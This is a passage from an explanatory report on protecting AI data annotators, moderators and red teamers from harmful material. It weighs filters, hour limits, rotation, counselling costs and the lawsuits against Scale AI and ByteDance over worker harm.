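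Training the pre-labelling model also takes earlier exposure, like that of Sama's workers.

### Making the material less intense

Employers can blur images, show them in black and white, hide faces, slow videos down or mute the sound. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* cites three experiments with blurring and other filters, published between 2019 and 2024. It reports that they found fewer negative feelings without a loss of efficiency, but gives no effect sizes. Feeling better after seeing a blurred image also doesn't show that blurring prevents depression after a year of the work.

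Zhang and colleagues asked workers to rate how useful they found such tools on a scale from 1 to 5. Speed controls for video and audio scored highest, at 4.1, followed by automatic warnings and automatic verification, both at 3.9. People who worked with the material for longer without a break found blurring and hidden faces more useful. The survey didn't measure whether people who used the tools were healthier.

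Many workers don't use the protective tools they have. Twenty-four of the 67 respondents could turn off video but never did. One interviewee looked at images unfiltered to understand the context, while another needed the black-and-white filter, so an adjustable filter would suit both.

Filters do little to protect preference annotators, who mostly read text. Software could hide a violent answer behind a short description, but an annotator has to read both answers to choose the better one.

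Limits on hours apply equally to text and images. In the same survey, 30 of the 67 respondents worked with the material for more than four hours a day without a break, and those who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43). This correlation supports regular breaks, but other differences between jobs could explain it. Gauthier and colleagues found no link between daily hours and the severity of PTSD or depression, so a four-hour limit is a precaution that has not been shown to be safe.

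Rotation spreads the same material over more people. Suppose a fifth of a team's work involves violent material. The employer can give everyone some of it every day, or assign each person to it full-time for one week in five. In surveys, moderators exposed every day reported clearly more distress than those exposed weekly or monthly, which slightly favours the second arrangement. But nobody in those surveys worked under a planned rotation, and a whole week of violent material might be worse than a little each day.

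Managers in social work similarly give each person a mixture of cases to prevent exhaustion. Pendse and colleagues suggest doing the same for red teamers, but haven't tested it.

In an experiment cited in *Longitudinal comparison*, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress. The experimenters suspected that long exposure to harmful content had left them too worn out to respond to the pictures.

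### Letting people refuse

A warning is useful only if the annotator can act on it. Zhang and colleagues recommend listing the types of content in the job advertisement and training new staff with AI-generated examples of each type. In workshops, 14 content workers broadly agreed with their recommendations but worried about how employers would carry them out. One said their own team was advertising a job with an "absurdly vague" description.

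These workshops show that the advice makes sense to people who do the work, but not that a warning reduces distress. Some people may also accept a job despite the warning because they need the money.

Letting annotators refuse tasks without losing pay would cost little if they did it sparingly. In the $5 example, a three-minute judgement costs $1 in wages. If annotators refuse 5% of tasks after reading for a minute, paying them for that minute adds less than 2% to the wage bill. The cost would rise if people refused tasks just because they were long or dull, but a vendor could see that pattern in its records without questioning every refusal.

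Refusal can affect the labels as well. If everyone who finds threats upsetting leaves the project, only people who find them easier to tolerate will judge how threatening an answer is. But making people stay doesn't solve this. One worker in Zhang and colleagues' study said that frequent exposure had hardened them and could cloud their judgement.

### Helping people afterwards

*Longitudinal comparison*, the most detailed study of a support programme, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also employed all six authors. Licensed professionals and trained coaches ran sessions during paid working time on skills such as calming the body after stress. Attendance was 80–90%.

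The main result was that secondary trauma stayed about the same. Scores, on a scale from 10 to 50, averaged 21.1 during the moderators' first three months in the job and 21.2 among those who had worked there for 11 to 16 months. The paper presents this as evidence of a protective effect, but it had no control group, so it can't show that scores would have risen without the programme.

Several features of the study could also have hidden harm:

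- Moderators had worked for about two months on average before the first measurement, so the study missed any harm in the first weeks.
- Only 131 of the 311 completed the third measurement. The researchers don't know how many of the others quit, how many hadn't worked there long enough and how many simply didn't reply.
- TaskUs screened applicants for psychological traits before hiring them, so the results may not apply to a vendor that takes anyone.
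- The surveys ran for 18 months, but the 131 people with all three measurements had only about 11 months between the first and last.

Other scores got slightly worse. Among those 131 people, burnout rose by 1.2 points and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6, both on scales from 10 to 50.

On a 40-point stress scale, 110 new moderators averaged 12.0 (low) and 131 experienced ones averaged 15.1 (moderate). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But no moderator was in both groups, so the experienced ones may have been more stressed from the start. Among moderators with two consecutive measurements, stress didn't change significantly.

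The TaskUs researchers argue that denying support to a control group would be unethical. They suggest comparing different programmes or different amounts of the same one. This would show which parts help while still giving everyone support.

There is even less evidence for ordinary counselling. All 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, and 48 had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. Those who had used it rated it 3.9 out of 5 on average. One interviewee called the sessions a waste because they weren't allowed to discuss problems outside work, and another said that well-being sessions weren't for vendors' staff.

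Moderators in other studies avoided counsellors because they feared their employer would find out, or that the details would traumatise the counsellor. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend keeping counsellors separate from the employer and offering exercises that don't require people to describe what they saw. They also recommend paying current and former moderators to support red teamers, because moderators often find it helpful to talk to colleagues. In one survey they cite, people who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental-health services were not. The services may still have helped, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to use them.

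Pendse and colleagues propose that red teamers borrow methods actors use to leave a role behind. A red teamer might use a separate username for hostile conversations, then talk with the team about how it felt to play the attacker. The paper does not report a trial of these methods on red teamers.

Annotators may still need care after a project ends, as many of the former Facebook moderators in Kenya apparently did. A contractor whose counselling ends with the project has no help with symptoms that appear or persist later.

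### What these measures cost

Limiting exposure can be the most expensive protection. If an annotator may spend only four hours of an eight-hour shift on harmful material, and the employer has no other work for them, the employer pays for eight hours and gets four hours of labels. Each label then costs twice as much in wages. If overhead rises in proportion, the $5 pair costs $10.

In practice the increase would usually be smaller. In the earlier example, annotators managed 30 productive hours in a 40-hour week, so limiting them to 20 raises the wage cost per label by half. If they spend the rest of the day on harmless material, such as comparing recipes, most of the extra cost disappears.

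Only the harmful pairs need the limit. If they make up 5% of 100,000 pairs, doubling their price adds $25,000 to a $500,000 project. If all the pairs were harmful, doubling the price would add $500,000.

Counselling is much cheaper. At an assumed $100 per worker per month, it costs about 63 cents an hour for someone who works 160 hours. In the $5 example, that adds about ten cents per pair.

The cost of protection relative to pay varies widely between workers. Two lawsuits against Scale AI include pay figures for its platform Outlier and similar work. In one, a former worker alleges that the company advertised $25 to $40 an hour, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). In the other, Amber Rogowicz alleges that her pay worked out at $15 an hour, according to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Second Employee Wage Lawsuit*.

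| Workers | Pay per hour | Pay per hour of labelling with a limit of 4 in 8 | Counselling as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama's labellers in Kenya, after tax | $1.32–2 | $2.64–4 | 31–47% |
| Outlier, as Rogowicz alleges | $15 | $30 | 4% |
| The $5 example | $20 | $40 | 3% |
| Scale AI, rate allegedly advertised | $25–40 | $50–80 | 1.6–2.5% |
| Average on Mercor | $111 | $222 | 0.6% |

The share for Sama's workers is so high because their pay was low. A counsellor in Nairobi may also charge less than the example assumes. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and counselling would have cost 5% of that. The four-hour limit would have added $1.32 to $2 in take-home pay to each hour of labelling, or 11–16% of what OpenAI paid. Taxes, office space and supervisors would have added to this.

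Counselling costs more per hour of annotation when annotators work part-time. For someone who works eight or nine hours a week, about the average at Mercor, $100 a month comes to about $2.80 per hour worked. That is still only 2.5% of Mercor's average hourly pay. Paying by the session would cost less if few annotators used the service.

The time spent in counselling also costs money. One paid hour a week at $20 adds about $87 a month, nearly as much as the counselling itself. Annotators may skip sessions if their employer doesn't adjust their targets. One workshop participant told Zhang and colleagues that they would be less likely to attend career events that took time away from their assigned production hours.

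Continued care can be expensive on short projects. In the earlier example, about 93 annotators delivered 100,000 pairs in six weeks. A further year of counselling for all of them would cost about $112,000, or 22% of the contract. If one in ten needed it, it would cost about $11,000.

### Who is responsible when protection fails?

Six people who had worked through Outlier sued Scale AI in federal court in California on January 17, 2025. In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, they claim that the work caused nightmares, depression, anxiety and PTSD. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure* sets out their main allegations:

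- The company didn't warn them during hiring how distressing the work could be.
- They often had to respond to prompts about suicide, murder and bomb-making.
- One plaintiff had to search for disturbing images and write prompts about them, and another answered real people who wanted to end their lives.
- The company ignored workers who asked for psychological help, and some faced retaliation after raising concerns.

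The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who did similar work as an independent contractor. They are suing for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to *Tasked with Troubling Content*, an article by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers. The firm advises companies to tell workers what they will see, investigate their complaints and let them opt out.

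Scale AI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said it follows the law, lets workers opt out and offers wellness programmes, according to Best of AI's *Scale AI is facing a third worker lawsuit in about a month*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. He also said it doesn't take on projects involving child sexual abuse material, according to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*. The plaintiffs say their work covered child abuse. Both statements could be true if the workers dealt with written prompts about abuse rather than illegal images.

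The company's records could settle part of the dispute, because they should show how often people opted out, whether those people then received less work, and how long requests for counselling went unanswered.

The current status of *Schuster* is unclear. Epstein Becker Green wrote that the court was still considering the case in 2025. A later account of a settlement in another case against Scale AI mentions a similar suit by Outlier workers but gives no outcome.

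### Why it matters who counts as an employee

In California, employees injured at work normally claim workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays without proof that the employer was at fault. In return, they usually can't sue the employer for negligence. Contractors can sue, but they have to prove fault and don't have this insurance. If a court decided that Scale AI's contractors were employees, they could gain wage protections but find it harder to sue for negligence.

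Under California's "ABC test", a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these:

1. The worker is free from the company's control.
2. The work is outside the company's usual business.
3. The worker runs an independent business doing the same kind of work.

The second condition is especially hard for a data-labelling company to meet, because labelling is its business. Steve McKinney, the former worker who said that Scale AI advertised $25 to $40 an hour, made this argument in a separate wage case. He also alleged that the company took screenshots of workers' computers and cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated.

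Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle McKinney's case, while denying liability. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that a court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for the company while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel represents workers in cases like this, so it has an interest in making the settlement seem important. The case was about pay and working conditions, and the settlement doesn't establish that the work made anyone ill. At $100 a month each, $12.5 million would pay for a year of counselling for about 10,400 people.

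Workers can't rely on federal regulators to bring such cases. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF.

### Can workers sue the client?

When a vendor employs the annotators, the laboratory can argue that safety was the vendor's job. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has made this argument against moderators employed by other companies. The moderators say that graphic videos appeared in queues that weren't supposed to contain them, and that ByteDance's productivity standards made the harm worse.

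In *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2022), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California initially dismissed the moderators' case. He ruled that workers' compensation blocked the claim even though they were suing ByteDance, their employers' client, and not the employers themselves. Under California law, a company that hires a contractor is generally presumed to hand over responsibility for safety. This doesn't apply if the client keeps control of the work and uses that control in a way that contributes to the injury, but the moderators hadn't described ByteDance's control in enough detail.

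The moderators tried again, and ByteDance replied that it had never prevented the employers from introducing the safety measures the moderators wanted. This time the judge dismissed the unfair-competition claim but let the case continue, according to Courthouse News. Shaak reports in *Class Action* that one moderator had to take some claims to private arbitration in November 2023.

By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory that sets the pace of work and designs the labelling tool may be easier to sue than one that only tells the vendor what data it wants. OpenAI's account of its contract with Sama shows how a client can leave both control and responsibility to its vendor, though that account wouldn't decide a case in Kenya, where the law is different.

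Workers could also negotiate protection in advance, starting with the looser confidentiality agreements that the Data Labelers Association wants. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body for red teamers modelled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. It could negotiate minimum recovery time after a session and arrange health insurance that continues between contracts.

SAG-AFTRA members qualify for insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. An annotator earning Mercor's average of roughly $930 a week would reach that income in about 30 weeks, and one working the example's 30 hours a week at $20 an hour would reach it in 46. Someone who took a single six-week project would probably not qualify, so a union scheme for annotators would need to set a much lower threshold or let vendors pay into it for each hour worked.
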